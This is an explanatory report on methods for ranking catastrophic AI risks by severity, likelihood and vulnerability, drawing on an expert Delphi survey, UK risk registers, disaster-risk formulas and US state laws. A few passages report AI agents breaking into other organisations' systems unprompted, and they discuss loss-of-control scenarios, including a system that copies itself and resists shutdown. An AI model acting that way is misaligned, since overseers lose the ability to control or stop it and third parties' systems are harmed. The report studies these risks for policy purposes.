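# How catastrophic AI risks are ranked by severity and by who is vulnerable

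## What a risk ranking measures

A risk ranking is an ordered list of possible harms. Governments, companies and research groups use these rankings to decide which risks deserve attention first. For artificial intelligence (AI), the AI Risk Repository, a catalogue at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), brings together 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks, ranging from leaked personal data to new weapons. The risk ranked first might be the worst, the most probable or the one that would hurt a particular group most, depending on what the ranking measures.

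*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 AI experts that MIT FutureTech, a research group, ran with the University of Queensland. The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer in several rounds, see each other's anonymous answers and may revise their own. The experts judged which of 24 kinds of AI risk are most severe, which people and sectors are most vulnerable to them, and who is most responsible for dealing with them.

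### The terms, in one example

A *hazard* is a source of possible harm, considered separately from who is exposed to it. One example is a ransomware attack on a hospital network, planned and partly written with AI. Ransomware is malicious software that locks an organisation's files until the owner pays. Such attacks are older than today's AI, but AI can automate launching them, which makes them faster and lets less skilled attackers carry them out, as the UK government notes in *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026).

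*Severity* (many organisations call it impact) is how bad the harm is if the attack happens. The Cabinet Office's *Cyber attack* scenario for health and social care, published in July 2023, describes a very bad case in which ransomware infects at least half of the system's computers and disrupts the rest, as organisations take systems offline or lose data. Hospitals cancel appointments and send emergency patients to other sites. Over the following months, some patients get worse because their conditions go undiagnosed. A much milder attack might leave one hospital without email for a morning. Both are ransomware attacks on hospitals, so a severity score means little without a description of the attack being scored.

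*Likelihood* is the probability that a harm of a stated severity happens within a stated period. The UK government estimates the likelihood of malicious events, such as cyber-attacks, over two years because those threats change quickly. It uses five years for other events. If the yearly chance stays constant, a 10% probability over two years is about 23% over five, so a reader who compares the two-year and five-year figures directly will underestimate how likely malicious events are relative to others.

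*Exposure* means the people, organisations or assets that the hazard could reach. Here, these are the hospitals whose machines the software could spread to, and the patients, staff and records that depend on them. The Cabinet Office based its scenario on WannaCry, a 2017 ransomware attack that affected about 30% of the trusts that run hospitals for England's National Health Service (NHS).

*Vulnerability* is how badly an event would harm a given person, group or sector. Two equally exposed hospitals can fare very differently if only one has tested its backups and rehearsed working on paper. The Cabinet Office expects the more resilient trusts to come back online sooner and take on patients from slower neighbours.

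Saeri and colleagues use "vulnerability" more broadly, to cover both exposure and sensitivity. Exposure is how far an actor's people, operations and assets interact with or depend on AI systems, and sensitivity is how much the actor would suffer if the hazard occurred. A high rating can therefore reflect heavy dependence on AI, poor defences, or both, and the rating alone does not show which.

### One set of risks, three orders

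Suppose that a regional health authority compares three risks over the next five years. All the figures are invented.

| Risk | Severity: deaths in the region if it happens | Likelihood within five years | Vulnerability: chance of serious harm to a dialysis patient if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epidemic from a pathogen designed with AI | 10,000 | 0.1% | 5% |
| AI-enabled ransomware attack on the hospital network | 50 | 10% | 30% |
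| Faulty AI tool for reading scans | 5 | 60% | 1% |

The epidemic ranks first by severity, followed by the ransomware attack and then the faulty tool. Ranking by likelihood reverses that order. The ransomware attack ranks first by vulnerability, because dialysis patients typically need treatment several times a week and cannot wait until the computers are restored. The epidemic ranks second and the tool third.

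The vulnerability order holds only for dialysis patients. For healthy adults with no treatment due, the epidemic would probably rank first. Researchers can also hold the hazard fixed and rank the people instead, as Saeri and colleagues did when they asked how vulnerable seven types of actor and 14 sectors of the economy were to each risk. This ranks groups and industries, and a reader would need further assumptions to turn it into a ranking of risks.

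### The formula from disaster science

Researchers who study floods and earthquakes often calculate risk as hazard times exposure times vulnerability. An early and explicit version of this formula came out of a meeting that the Office of the United Nations Disaster Relief Co-ordinator (UNDRO) held in Geneva in July 1979. The scientists and planners there lacked a shared vocabulary. UNDRO's own handbooks defined "vulnerability" as the chance of a natural event times the probable damage, while E. M. Fournier d'Albe of UNESCO defined "risk" as seismic hazard times vulnerability times value.

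UNDRO's *Report of Expert Group* sets out the terms on which the meeting settled, which are close to Fournier d'Albe's:

- Natural hazard is the probability that a potentially damaging natural phenomenon occurs in a given area within a given period.
- Vulnerability is the degree of loss that a phenomenon of a given magnitude causes, from 0 (no damage) to 1 (total loss).
- Elements at risk are the population, buildings, services and economic activities in the area, roughly what later writers call exposure.

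Hazard and vulnerability determine the "specific risk", an expected degree of loss. Multiplying the specific risk by the elements at risk gives the risk, measured in lives lost, injuries or damage.

The same arithmetic works for the hospital network. Suppose 200,000 appointments are at risk. A small attack has a 10% chance of happening within five years and would cancel 5% of them; a large attack has a 1% chance and would cancel 60%. The specific risk is (0.10 × 0.05) + (0.01 × 0.60) = 0.011, and the expected loss is 0.011 × 200,000, or 2,200 appointments. The large attack accounts for slightly more than half of that loss, although it is one-tenth as likely.

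An annex to the UNDRO report gives the general form, in which the analyst multiplies the damage at each magnitude by the probability density of that magnitude and integrates over the whole range. The data could not support the full calculation, so the annex recommends simplifying it and ends with a sum over a few steps, much like the one above.

Later UN definitions are looser. The *Global Assessment Report on Disaster Risk Reduction 2015*, from the UN's disaster reduction office (UNISDR), calls disaster risk a "function" of hazard, exposure and vulnerability, so the three need not be multiplied. PreventionWeb's *Understanding disaster risk* defines a hazard as a process, phenomenon or human activity that may cause harm. This definition can include a cyber-attack, but it no longer includes probability, which an analyst has to add separately.

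Another difficulty in applying the formula to AI is that criminals choose targets partly for their weakness, whereas weak buildings do not make an earthquake more likely. A hospital with poor defences may therefore face both a higher chance of attack and a greater loss from it. An analyst who estimates the two separately, using the probability of attack for an average hospital, will understate the risk to the weakest hospitals.

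### Risk registers

Most working rankings are kept in a *risk register*, a maintained list of risks with scores and often a named owner for each. States keep these registers, and the UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), published in July, is the public version of an internal security assessment. It covers 95 risks, counting eight linked scenarios, and rates them on five-point scales of likelihood and impact. Each entry describes a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version of the event after assessors exclude highly unlikely extremes.

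AI has no single place on that grid. The UK government treats it as a chronic risk, a long-term pressure like climate change, and assesses it by a separate method. Officials responsible for sudden emergencies must still show how AI could make those emergencies worse. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology keeps an AI risk register, which includes scenarios in which people lose control of AI systems, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an answer to a parliamentary question by the security minister Jarvis (2026).

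Organisations also keep their own risk registers, and the UK government advises private companies to review theirs. For example, NHS England (2025), which leads the health service in England, presented its strategic register to its board in December 2025. Each risk has three scores, calculated by multiplying a likelihood from 1 to 5 by an impact from 1 to 5: inherent (with no controls, or with every control failing), current (with existing controls working) and target (what future work should achieve). A catastrophic cyber-attack had an inherent score of 25, the maximum. Its current score was also 25, so existing controls had not lowered the score. The target was 20, and the Director General for Technology and Data owned the risk.

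The AI Risk Repository, which researchers maintain, is similar but closer to a catalogue. It sorts risks by type and does not assign anyone to reduce them.

An expert survey differs from a risk register mainly in what happens after the risks are scored. The owner of a register entry reviews the score as circumstances change and answers to a board or a minister for lowering it. A survey gathers opinions during a fixed period, and the experts have no duty to act on them. Saeri and colleagues say that their figures summarise what experts believed and are not calibrated frequencies of real events.

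Register scores are judgments rather than measurements. In *Risk management*, a paper for NHS England's board, Marsh and Lester (2026) attribute several falling scores to "risk owners' perceptions" of clearer direction and stronger governance. These owners are responsible for reducing the risks they judge, which is a reason for outsiders to check the scores. NHS England's board challenged some of the targets, and the UK government puts its national assessments before panels of outside experts.

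Two careful registers can also rate the same risk differently. The national register gives a future pandemic a catastrophic impact and a likelihood of 5–25%, and lists it among the country's most significant risks. NHS England rates a cyber incident above a pandemic. When its board asked why, Marsh and Lester gave two reasons. The national register covers the whole country, while NHS England considers only its own organisation and the health system linked to it. NHS England also counts pandemic preparations already in place as reducing its risk. Neither reason involves a disagreement about the threats themselves. After the board's question, the responsible team added pandemic preparedness to NHS England's operational register.

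### What ISO 31000 and NIST ask for

Discussions of how to prioritise AI risks often refer to *Risk management* (2018), also known as ISO 31000, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) that applies to any kind of organisation. It defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", an effect that may be good or bad. Under the standard, an organisation should set its own criteria before assessing anything, including how it will measure consequences and likelihood, how it will work out the level of a risk, and how much risk it is willing to take. It then compares its findings with those criteria and may decide to act, study the matter further, or do nothing more.

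Saeri and colleagues describe ISO 31000 as advising organisations to rank risks by "likelihood-weighted impact" and to spend effort in proportion to expected harm. The standard's text is less prescriptive and contains no formula for combining likelihood with consequence. ISO tells organisations to weigh the benefits of each possible treatment against its cost, effort and disadvantages, and to state the order in which they will carry out the treatments. A grave risk that nobody can do much about might come low in that order. The standard also ties risk to an organisation's own objectives, so harm to outsiders could count for little if those objectives don't cover it, although ISO does ask organisations to consider the views of those affected.

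The chapter *Framing Risk* in the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), treats the risk of a harmful event as a function of the magnitude of the harm and its likelihood. The highest risks in a given setting call for the most urgent attention and the most thorough risk management. Systems that affect people directly or were trained on sensitive data may deserve a higher priority from the start.

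NIST adds a rule that applies regardless of rank. If a system presents unacceptable risk, for instance because severe harm is already occurring or "catastrophic risks are present", development and deployment should stop safely until the organisation can manage the risk sufficiently. NIST leaves organisations to decide how much risk is acceptable, within applicable laws and sector rules, so two companies could follow the framework faithfully and stop at different points.

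NIST addresses vulnerability in its advice on measurement, not as a separate part of its definition of risk. It advises that harms may affect groups differently and that the people harmed are not always the users. NIST is now revising the framework. In July 2025 the White House told it to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. Experts surveyed that autumn by Saeri and colleagues put false or misleading information among the five most severe AI risks.

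## Deciding which risks to list, over what period and against what baseline

Before anyone scores the risks, someone has to list and describe them, choose a time period and decide what to compare the harm with. These choices can change the ranking even if nobody changes their mind about the dangers.

### What goes on the list

Most of the risks in the AI Risk Repository fit into a taxonomy that Peter Slattery and colleagues built from the earlier frameworks. The taxonomy has seven domains, divided into 24 subdomains. Saeri and colleagues used these subdomains as the risks in their survey.

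| Domain | Subdomains |
|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | Discrimination; toxic content; unequal performance across groups |
| Privacy and security | Loss of privacy; AI security vulnerabilities |
| Misinformation | False information; loss of consensus reality |
| Malicious actors and misuse | Disinformation and influence; weapons and cyberattacks; fraud and scams |
| Human–computer interaction | Overreliance and unsafe use; loss of human agency |
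| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Power centralisation; inequality and unemployment; devaluation of human effort; competitive dynamics; governance failure; environmental harm |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | AI misalignment; dangerous capabilities; lack of capability or robustness; lack of transparency; AI welfare; multi-agent risks |

Saeri and colleagues wanted experts to rate clearly distinct risks, and they describe the taxonomy's categories as designed to cover everything without overlapping. In a footnote, however, they explain that Slattery and colleagues put each risk in the most relevant subdomain without treating the subdomains as mutually exclusive.

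The categories "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks" overlap most clearly. Dangerous capabilities are things an AI system can do, such as deceive people, design weapons or break into computers. They can cause harm through misuse, accident or misalignment, when a system acts against human goals. Weapons and cyberattacks covers people who deliberately use AI to attack others. An AI system that helps someone make a bioweapon plausibly belongs in both, as Saeri and colleagues acknowledge. Experts gave the two categories almost the same chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 (21.5% and 21.0%), and they probably had some of the same disasters in mind for both.

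Participants also counted harms from one category when rating another. Slattery and colleagues define false information as something AI systems produce or spread inadvertently, and fraud and scams have their own category. One participant nevertheless justified a severe rating for false information by citing scam losses, which the participant put at around $10 billion a year in Australia alone.

Two entries are conditions that make harms more likely. Competitive dynamics means developers or states race to deploy AI, which makes them more likely to release unsafe systems. Governance failure means regulation and oversight do not keep up. Suppose a company rushes out a model to beat a rival, no regulator has the power to stop it, and terrorists use the model to make a pathogen. The resulting epidemic could count towards competitive dynamics, governance failure, dangerous capabilities, and weapons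 and cyberattacks, so adding up the 24 probabilities would count some disasters several times. Saeri and colleagues did not estimate the chance of at least one catastrophe, and they warn that the catastrophes are likely to be correlated.

It makes sense to rate conditions such as competitive dynamics, because slowing a race might reduce several harms at once. But a condition's score reflects the harms it leads to, so a condition with many consequences can outrank each of them. Competitive dynamics had a mean severity of 3.49 out of 5, the same as dangerous capabilities and as weapons and cyberattacks. Moving it to a separate list of causes would open a place in the top five.

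The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, written for the UK government's 2023 risk register, describes the register's aim as covering a representative range of risks rather than every risk. Planners can then prepare for consequences that many emergencies share. An older internal guide, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) published, apparently allowed officials to leave out a risk if they had too little evidence to assess it. Such a rule would exclude risks from new technologies more often than floods. So a risk's absence from the register is weak evidence that officials think it is small.

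### Splitting and merging

Both the number of categories and their content matter. Among the study's five most severe risks, weapons and cyberattacks had the second-highest chance of catastrophe, at 21.0%, followed by power centralisation (18.0%), competitive dynamics (16.6%) and false information (12.8%).

Suppose the researchers had listed weapons and cyberattacks separately. Assume both are equally likely to cause a catastrophe and are independent, so that one happening does not change the chance of the other. If each has probability *p*, the chance that neither happens is (1 − *p*)². For the combined risk to stay at 21%, this must equal 0.79, so *p* = 1 − √0.79, or about 11.1%. Both categories would then rank below false information, although the danger has not changed.

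The result depends on how the two catastrophes are related. If they were equally likely but could never happen in the same period, each would have a probability of 10.5%. If they always happened together, each would keep the full 21% and neither would fall in the ranking. The probabilities could also be unequal. If weapons alone had an 18% chance, an independent 3.7% chance for cyberattacks would bring the total to 21%.

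Merging categories has the opposite effect. A single category combining "dangerous capabilities" with "weapons and cyberattacks" would have a probability of 21.5% if the first included every catastrophe in the second, 38% if the two were independent, and 42.5% if they could never happen together. It would probably rank first in all three cases, but by very different margins.

Splitting a risk into two categories can also change how it ranks in a vote. Saeri and colleagues asked all the experts to pick up to three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, while disinformation and influence had 22.1% and loss of consensus reality had 21.6%. The last two are closely related, since both concern AI-made falsehoods and their effect on politics. If they had been one category and the other votes had stayed the same, that category would have come first unless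 at least 78% of the people who chose loss of consensus reality had also chosen disinformation.

Saeri and colleagues accepted broad categories because finer ones would have lengthened an already long survey. They acknowledge that one category, "weapons and cyberattacks", covers everything from national autonomous weapons programmes to lone individuals misusing ready-made tools.

The Cabinet Office has a more practical rule for its register. It adds a scenario when the impacts would be substantially different or would need significantly different planning, so coastal, river and surface-water floods have separate entries. The rule at least gives a reason for splitting a risk that doesn't depend on how the separate entries will rank.

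In the 2023 edition, officials grouped some sensitive risks by theme to keep the details secret, and plotted each group at its average score. A group containing a rare disaster (likelihood 1, impact 5) and a frequent nuisance (likelihood 5, impact 1) would appear at likelihood 3 and impact 3, which describes neither risk accurately.

The register also divides cyber-attacks by target. The 2026 edition has new entries for attacks on data infrastructure, water infrastructure and police systems. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* gives all three a likelihood of 5–25% and a "moderate" impact, which means up to 200 deaths and costs of hundreds of millions of pounds. The Delphi study puts all AI-enabled cyber-attacks worldwide into one category, together with all weapons. This helps to explain why cyber-attacks look moderate in the register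 but rank near the top in the Delphi study.

### A scenario or a whole category

Each entry in the UK register describes one event, the reasonable worst-case scenario, and both scores refer to that event. The pandemic scenario, for example, assumes that up to half the population falls ill, as the UK government explains. A planner can work out from this how many staff might be absent. The likelihood score is the chance that the scenario happens at least once in the period, in five bands:

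| Score | Chance within the period |
|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% |
| 2 | 0.2–1% |
| 3 | 1–5% |
| 4 | 5–25% |
| 5 | Above 25% |

The top band starts at only 25% because all the risks in the national assessment are fairly unlikely.

For accidents and natural hazards, departments estimate likelihood from data, models and expert analysis. For malicious risks, they combine the attackers' intent and capability with the target's vulnerability. Poor defences therefore raise the likelihood score, which partly accounts for criminals' preference for poorly defended hospitals.

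Officials still have to decide which version of an event is the worst plausible one, and their choice changes the entry's position on the grid even when the threat is the same. In the earlier invented example, a hospital network faces a 10% chance of a small attack and a 1% chance of a large one. If officials describe the small attack, the entry has a likelihood of 4 and a modest impact, while describing the large one lowers the likelihood to the border between 2 and 3 and raises the impact.

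Rating a category avoids this choice. The Delphi experts spread 100 percentage points across five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, so their ratings cover both mild and extreme versions of a risk. But two experts may have very different events in mind, as Saeri and colleagues note, and the average is of little use to an emergency planner.

Using several scenarios for each risk would keep some advantages of both methods. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Building resilience*, which draws on a review of the national method, recommends developing scenarios to explore uncertainty. The COVID-19 Inquiry criticised the UK's reliance on single scenarios.

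Leaving out "highly unlikely extremes" is especially difficult for AI, because specialists disagree about which outcomes are extreme. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%, according to LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack by rogue* (2026). Officials would leave human extinction out before any scoring began if they thought the chance negligible, but they could not dismiss it as too unlikely to plan for if they accepted Hubinger's estimate.

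### How far ahead to look

The UK register's different periods for attacks and accidents can change a risk's score as well as its percentage. A malicious risk with a 4% chance over two years scores 3. An accident with the same chance each year would have a 9.7% chance over five years and score 4, one band higher on the matrix.

Saeri and colleagues used a five-year period for every risk, ending in September 2030. They thought a shorter period, such as three years, would tie experts' answers too closely to what AI could already do, while 10 or 15 years would add uncertainty without making the answers much more useful. A fixed end date gives more weight to harms that arrive soon. A disaster that experts expect in 2033 adds nothing to a risk's score, however bad it would be, and a gradual loss of jobs counts only for the part that happens by September 2030.

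With AI, it is also unsafe to assume that the yearly chance of a catastrophe stays constant. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports findings from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete on its own was doubling every eight months, and that by February 2026 it was doubling in under five months. Over a two-year assessment, task length would grow 8 times if it doubled every eight months and about 28 times if it doubled every five. Task length is not the same as danger, but an average likelihood for the whole period would probably be too high for the first months and too low for the last.

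Estimates also go out of date. The Delphi experts gave their answers between September and November 2025. In November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre received more reports of AI-assisted cyber-attacks than in the previous six months combined.

### Whether AI is an emergency or a long-term pressure

The UK government classes AI as a chronic risk and so leaves it off the register's matrix, but the matrix does include AI-related cyber risks. The Cabinet Office's July 2026 press release, *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register*, links the new cyber entries to the rapid spread and growing sophistication of AI.

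The register first included AI in 2023. Darren Jones, then an opposition MP, complained that AI was "barely mentioned", according to Tech Monitor's *AI, cybersecurity and drone attack threats pinpointed in 2023 UK National Risk* (2023). In 2026, as Chief Secretary to the Prime Minister, he announced that year's edition to Parliament.

The UK government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, published in July 2025, covers 26 chronic risks, from AI to plant pests. Officials thought scores based on probability were less effective for lasting problems that affect whole systems. They reviewed the evidence for each risk, used workshops and existing scenarios to explore possible futures, and mapped how the risks could make one another worse. They gave no scores, so the analysis does not show whether AI matters more or less than the other 25 risks.

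Its chapter on AI discusses biased decisions, fraud, disinformation, job losses and a possible arms race. It also connects AI with two kinds of emergency on the register: cyber-attacks and attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It does not discuss people losing control of AI systems.

When asked in February 2026 whether the next national register would include loss-of-control scenarios, the security minister, Jarvis, did not promise to add them. He mentioned the science department's AI risk register, which already covers them along with other risks to national security, defence, the economy and society, but he gave no scores from it. None of the additions the government described in July was a loss-of-control scenario.

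There are reasonable grounds for keeping AI off the matrix. Local emergency planners need events to prepare for, and AI is not an event. In 2023 the Cabinet Office said it left out chronic risks to make the register more usable for these planners. If malware shuts down a hospital, the staff need the same backup plans whether a person or an AI system wrote the malware. A separate AI entry could also count the same attack twice, under both AI and cyber. Many of AI's effects, such as changes in employment, call for new policy over several years rather than an emergency response.

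These arguments work less well for loss of control, which could happen suddenly. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI* reports that in 2026 AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems without anyone telling them to. In October the UK government promised to prepare better for serious incidents involving autonomous AI. The law firm Burges Salmon's *Preparing for AI emergencies* reports that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, wants ministers to have emergency powers to direct AI companies and, if necessary, restrict access to models. The government has rejected a statutory "kill switch", arguing that blocking models in Britain would not stop people developing or misusing them elsewhere.

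Climate change shows how the two approaches can fit together. The government treats it as a chronic risk but lists the floods and heatwaves it worsens separately on the matrix. The cyber entries already do something similar for AI-enabled misuse, though no entry covers an autonomous system that copies itself across networks and resists shutdown. Officials would find the likelihood of such an incident hard to estimate, partly because their method for malicious risks starts from an attacker's intent. But the likelihood bands are wide, and the register already shows uncertainty, with a range from 1% to above 25% for a major digital outage. The case for adding a loss-of-control scenario seems stronger than the case against, because an entry would oblige officials to describe the event and the response it needs.

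### Total harm or the harm AI adds

One participant in the Delphi study asked whether experts rating unequal performance were measuring "some notion of absolute harm" or the difference between a world with AI and one without it.

The participant's example was the estimated glomerular filtration rate, a formula that estimates how well a person's kidneys work. Some versions overestimate kidney function in certain groups of patients. Those patients are then less likely to get a transplant and more likely to die waiting, which the participant suggested might cause dozens to hundreds of deaths a year. Whether the formula is responsible for all of those deaths depends on what would be used instead. A more accurate blood test might prevent many of them, but if the patients' insurance would not pay for the test, removing the formula might save far fewer people.

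The choice of baseline can reverse a ranking, as these invented figures for yearly expected deaths in one country show:

| Risk | With AI | Without AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed diagnoses in clinics that use an AI tool | 300 | 340 | −40 |
| Cyber-attacks on hospitals | 100 | 70 | +30 |
| Epidemics from engineered pathogens | 60 | 20 | +40 |

Missed diagnoses cause the most total deaths and engineered pathogens the fewest. Counting only the deaths that AI adds reverses the order and shows that the diagnostic tool saves lives.

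The baseline matters most for harms that are older than AI, such as fraud and discrimination. For misaligned AI, total harm and the harm AI adds are the same, because the harm could not happen without AI. Counting total harm in a survey therefore tends to rank familiar problems higher relative to new ones. The participant who cited Australian scam losses seems to have counted total harm, since many of those scams would have happened without AI.

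Saeri and colleagues compared two scenarios, business as usual and pragmatic mitigations. Both include AI, so the comparison shows how much harm experts expect extra safeguards to prevent, not how likely a comparable catastrophe would be without AI. Experts expected the mitigations to lower the chance of catastrophe from 16.6% to 7% for competitive dynamics and from 18% to 11% for power centralisation.

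A world without AI also becomes harder to describe as more people use AI. Clinics that have relied on an AI tool for years may no longer employ enough specialists to go back to the old method, so removing the tool could leave patients with worse care than they had before the clinics adopted it.

The right baseline depends on the decision. A hospital preparing for cyber-attacks needs the total, because it has to treat every patient affected, whatever part AI played. A regulator deciding whether clinics may use the diagnostic tool needs the difference the tool makes. Based on these figures, it would have good reason to allow the tool, even though missed diagnoses cause the most deaths in the table.

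## Building a severity scale

Once assessors have chosen their risks, period and baseline, they have to rate how bad each harm would be. This is difficult because AI could cause very different kinds of harm. An engineered epidemic kills people, a wave of scams costs them money, and a surveillance system reduces their privacy. Ranking these harms together requires a scale that sets how many deaths, how much lost money and how much lost privacy count as equally bad.

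### Five levels and ten kinds of harm

Saeri and colleagues used five levels: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. They described each level in ten areas. Five concern material harm: to people's bodies, infrastructure, property, finances and the environment. The other five concern toxic or malicious content, unequal treatment, human and civil rights, democratic norms, and privacy. These descriptions are called anchors, because they are meant to fix what each level means for every expert. Here are the anchors for the top three levels in four of the areas:

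| Area | Level 3: substantial | Level 4: severe | Level 5: catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | 1–99 casualties | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | More than 1 million deaths, or an existential threat to humanity |
| Financial loss | $1 million–$100 million | $100 million–$10 billion | $100 billion to more than $10 trillion |
| Democratic norms | Systematic voter suppression and weakened democratic institutions | Breakdown of democratic institutions and authoritarian takeover | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in |
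| Privacy | Breach of identifiable data on up to 1 million people | Breach affecting more than 1 million people, up to a society-wide collapse of privacy | Total surveillance state or global loss of privacy |

"Lock-in" means that an authoritarian system becomes so entrenched that nobody can remove it.

The anchors measure different things. Those for deaths and dollars have numerical limits. The privacy anchors count people at level 3 but describe a kind of state at level 5. The anchors for democratic norms have no numbers, so an expert has to judge whether, for example, a takeover in one small country is as severe as one in a large country.

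### Where the scale came from

The ten areas come from a framework in *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023), a report for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. Hoffmann and Frase wanted to help people who keep databases of AI incidents record harms consistently. Their framework separates tangible harms, such as injuries and lost money, from intangible ones, such as bias and violations of privacy. CSET's annotators identified deaths most consistently and disagreed more often about whether an intangible harm had happened. In one case, an AI camera at a Scottish football club kept following a referee's bald head instead of the ball. Some people might see this as only an inconvenience, and others as emotional distress. Hoffmann and Frase left measuring severity to future work.

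Simon Mylius supplied the levels. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes a tool that uses a language model to rate the severity of reported AI incidents in each of the ten areas. Spot-checks suggested that about 20% of incidents may have a rating one or two levels away from a human's, and these differences were more common in the areas without numbers. Mylius warns that the scale does "not assert equivalence between harm levels across categories". A 4 for privacy is worse than a 3 for privacy, but not necessarily as bad as a 4 for physical harm.

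Mylius rates single incidents, but Saeri and colleagues adapted the scale for Delphi experts to rate all the harm a category of risk might cause worldwide in five years. On the Delphi scale, a financial loss below $10,000 is negligible and one below $1 million is minor. Hoffmann and Frase mention a deepfake scam that took several hundred thousand dollars from a British company in 2019. A few such scams would push the whole category past "minor", so an expert who applied the anchors literally would have used only the top three levels for most familiar risks.

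It is also unclear whether experts were supposed to add losses together. According to MIT FutureTech, which published an online chart of the ratings, the question asked how likely each level of harm was "to occur" from the risk over five years. An expert could reasonably answer about the total harm or about the worst single event. One participant thought that even with safeguards it would be hard to keep the cost of AI discrimination under $20 billion a year. At that rate, losses over five years would reach $100 billion, a catastrophic total, even if no single event cost more than a few million.

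Six experts tested the survey in advance while thinking aloud. The draft scale counted a financial loss as catastrophic from $10 billion. The testers found this too low compared with the other anchors, and estimates of the yearly damage from some risks were already higher. Saeri and colleagues raised the threshold to $100 billion but left the top of "severe" at $10 billion, so losses between the two, such as $50 billion, don't fit any level. The anchors for property damage have the same gap.

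The gap covers some plausible losses. A type of fraud that cost $12 billion a year would fall inside it whether an expert counted one year or all five. Saeri and colleagues decided against adding a sixth level because it would have made the survey harder without making the answers much more precise. They could have closed the gap without another level by extending "severe" up to $100 billion.

### How many dollars for a death

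If two harms belong at the same level, the scale treats them as roughly equal. One can therefore divide the money by the deaths to see what the scale implies about the value of a life:

| Point on the Delphi scale | Deaths | Financial loss | Dollars per death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom of level 3 | 1 | $1 million | $1 million |
| Bottom of level 4 | 100 | $100 million | $1 million |
| Top of level 4 | 1 million | $10 billion | $10,000 |
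| Bottom of level 5 | 1 million | $100 billion | $100,000 |

(The anchor for level 3 refers to "casualties", which can include injured people. The table counts them all as deaths.)

The implied value per death falls by a factor of 100 within level 4, because the range for deaths is much wider than the range for money. The change after the pilot test helped, because with the original threshold of $10 billion, level 5 would have started at only $10,000 per death.

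Governments make a similar comparison when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. They use the *value of a statistical life*, which is based on what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of dying. If each of 100,000 people would pay $100 to lower that risk by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay $10 million to prevent, on average, one death among them. In recent years, US federal agencies have used values of more than $10 million.

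At $10 million per death, a million deaths would be equivalent to a loss of $10 trillion, 100 times the Delphi threshold of $100 billion. A $100 billion loss would be equivalent to 10,000 deaths, which is well inside level 4. The comparison is rough. Studies find lower values in poorer countries, where people have less to spend on safety, and a method based on small individual risks may not suit a disaster that kills a million people. But the value per death would have to be 100 times lower, or $100,000, for a million deaths to be equivalent to a $100 billion loss.

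The anchor for level 5 mentions "economic collapse", but $100 billion is only about 0.1% of what the world produces in a year, and losing that much over five years would not collapse the world economy. This weakens one possible defence of the lower money threshold, which is that a financial disaster also causes hunger, illness and unrest. An expert who went by the words would have needed a much larger disaster to choose level 5 than one who went by the number.

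Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the anchors may not be equivalent. For example, they say authoritarian lock-in might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. They suggest a separate Delphi study to agree on a better scale.

### Thresholds joined by "or"

A harm is catastrophic on this scale if it meets any one of the level 5 anchors, such as killing more than a million people or costing more than $100 billion. Suppose that AI-generated scams cost 500 million people slightly more than $200 each, and that an engineered pathogen kills two million people. Both harms count as catastrophic, but if each death is valued at $10 million, the epidemic is about 200 times as bad as the scams.

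A probability of "catastrophe" from such a scale can therefore mean different things for different risks. The Delphi experts gave most of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, but this does not mean they gave each a 10% chance of killing a million people. Saeri and colleagues suspect that some experts concentrated on one area, such as money, because it was easier to quantify. The ratings don't show how much of a risk's probability came from deaths and how much from financial loss.

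The top level also has no upper limit, so an epidemic that kills 1.1 million people receives the same score as an event that kills all eight billion. Saeri and colleagues note that an earlier forecasting tournament used a much higher threshold for a catastrophe, about 800 million deaths.

Asking about each type of harm separately would solve much of this problem. Researchers could ask for the chance of more than a million deaths, then for the chance of a loss above $100 billion, and publish both. The survey would be longer, but a health ministry would learn more from estimates for even two or three types of harm than from a single combined figure.

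### Thresholds in law and company policy

Lawmakers and companies use the same kind of threshold to decide when special duties apply. California's law on advanced AI models, SB 53, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. Under the text in the AGORA archive of AI laws, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the harm counts only if the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or escapes the control of its developer or user.

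New York's RAISE Act originally had a higher threshold for people. It was set at 100 or more deaths, or $1 billion in damage, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The state amended the law in March 2026, and the final version takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, reports that New York and California now share one definition of catastrophic risk. California had also lowered its threshold. An earlier draft of SB 53 set it at 100 people, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

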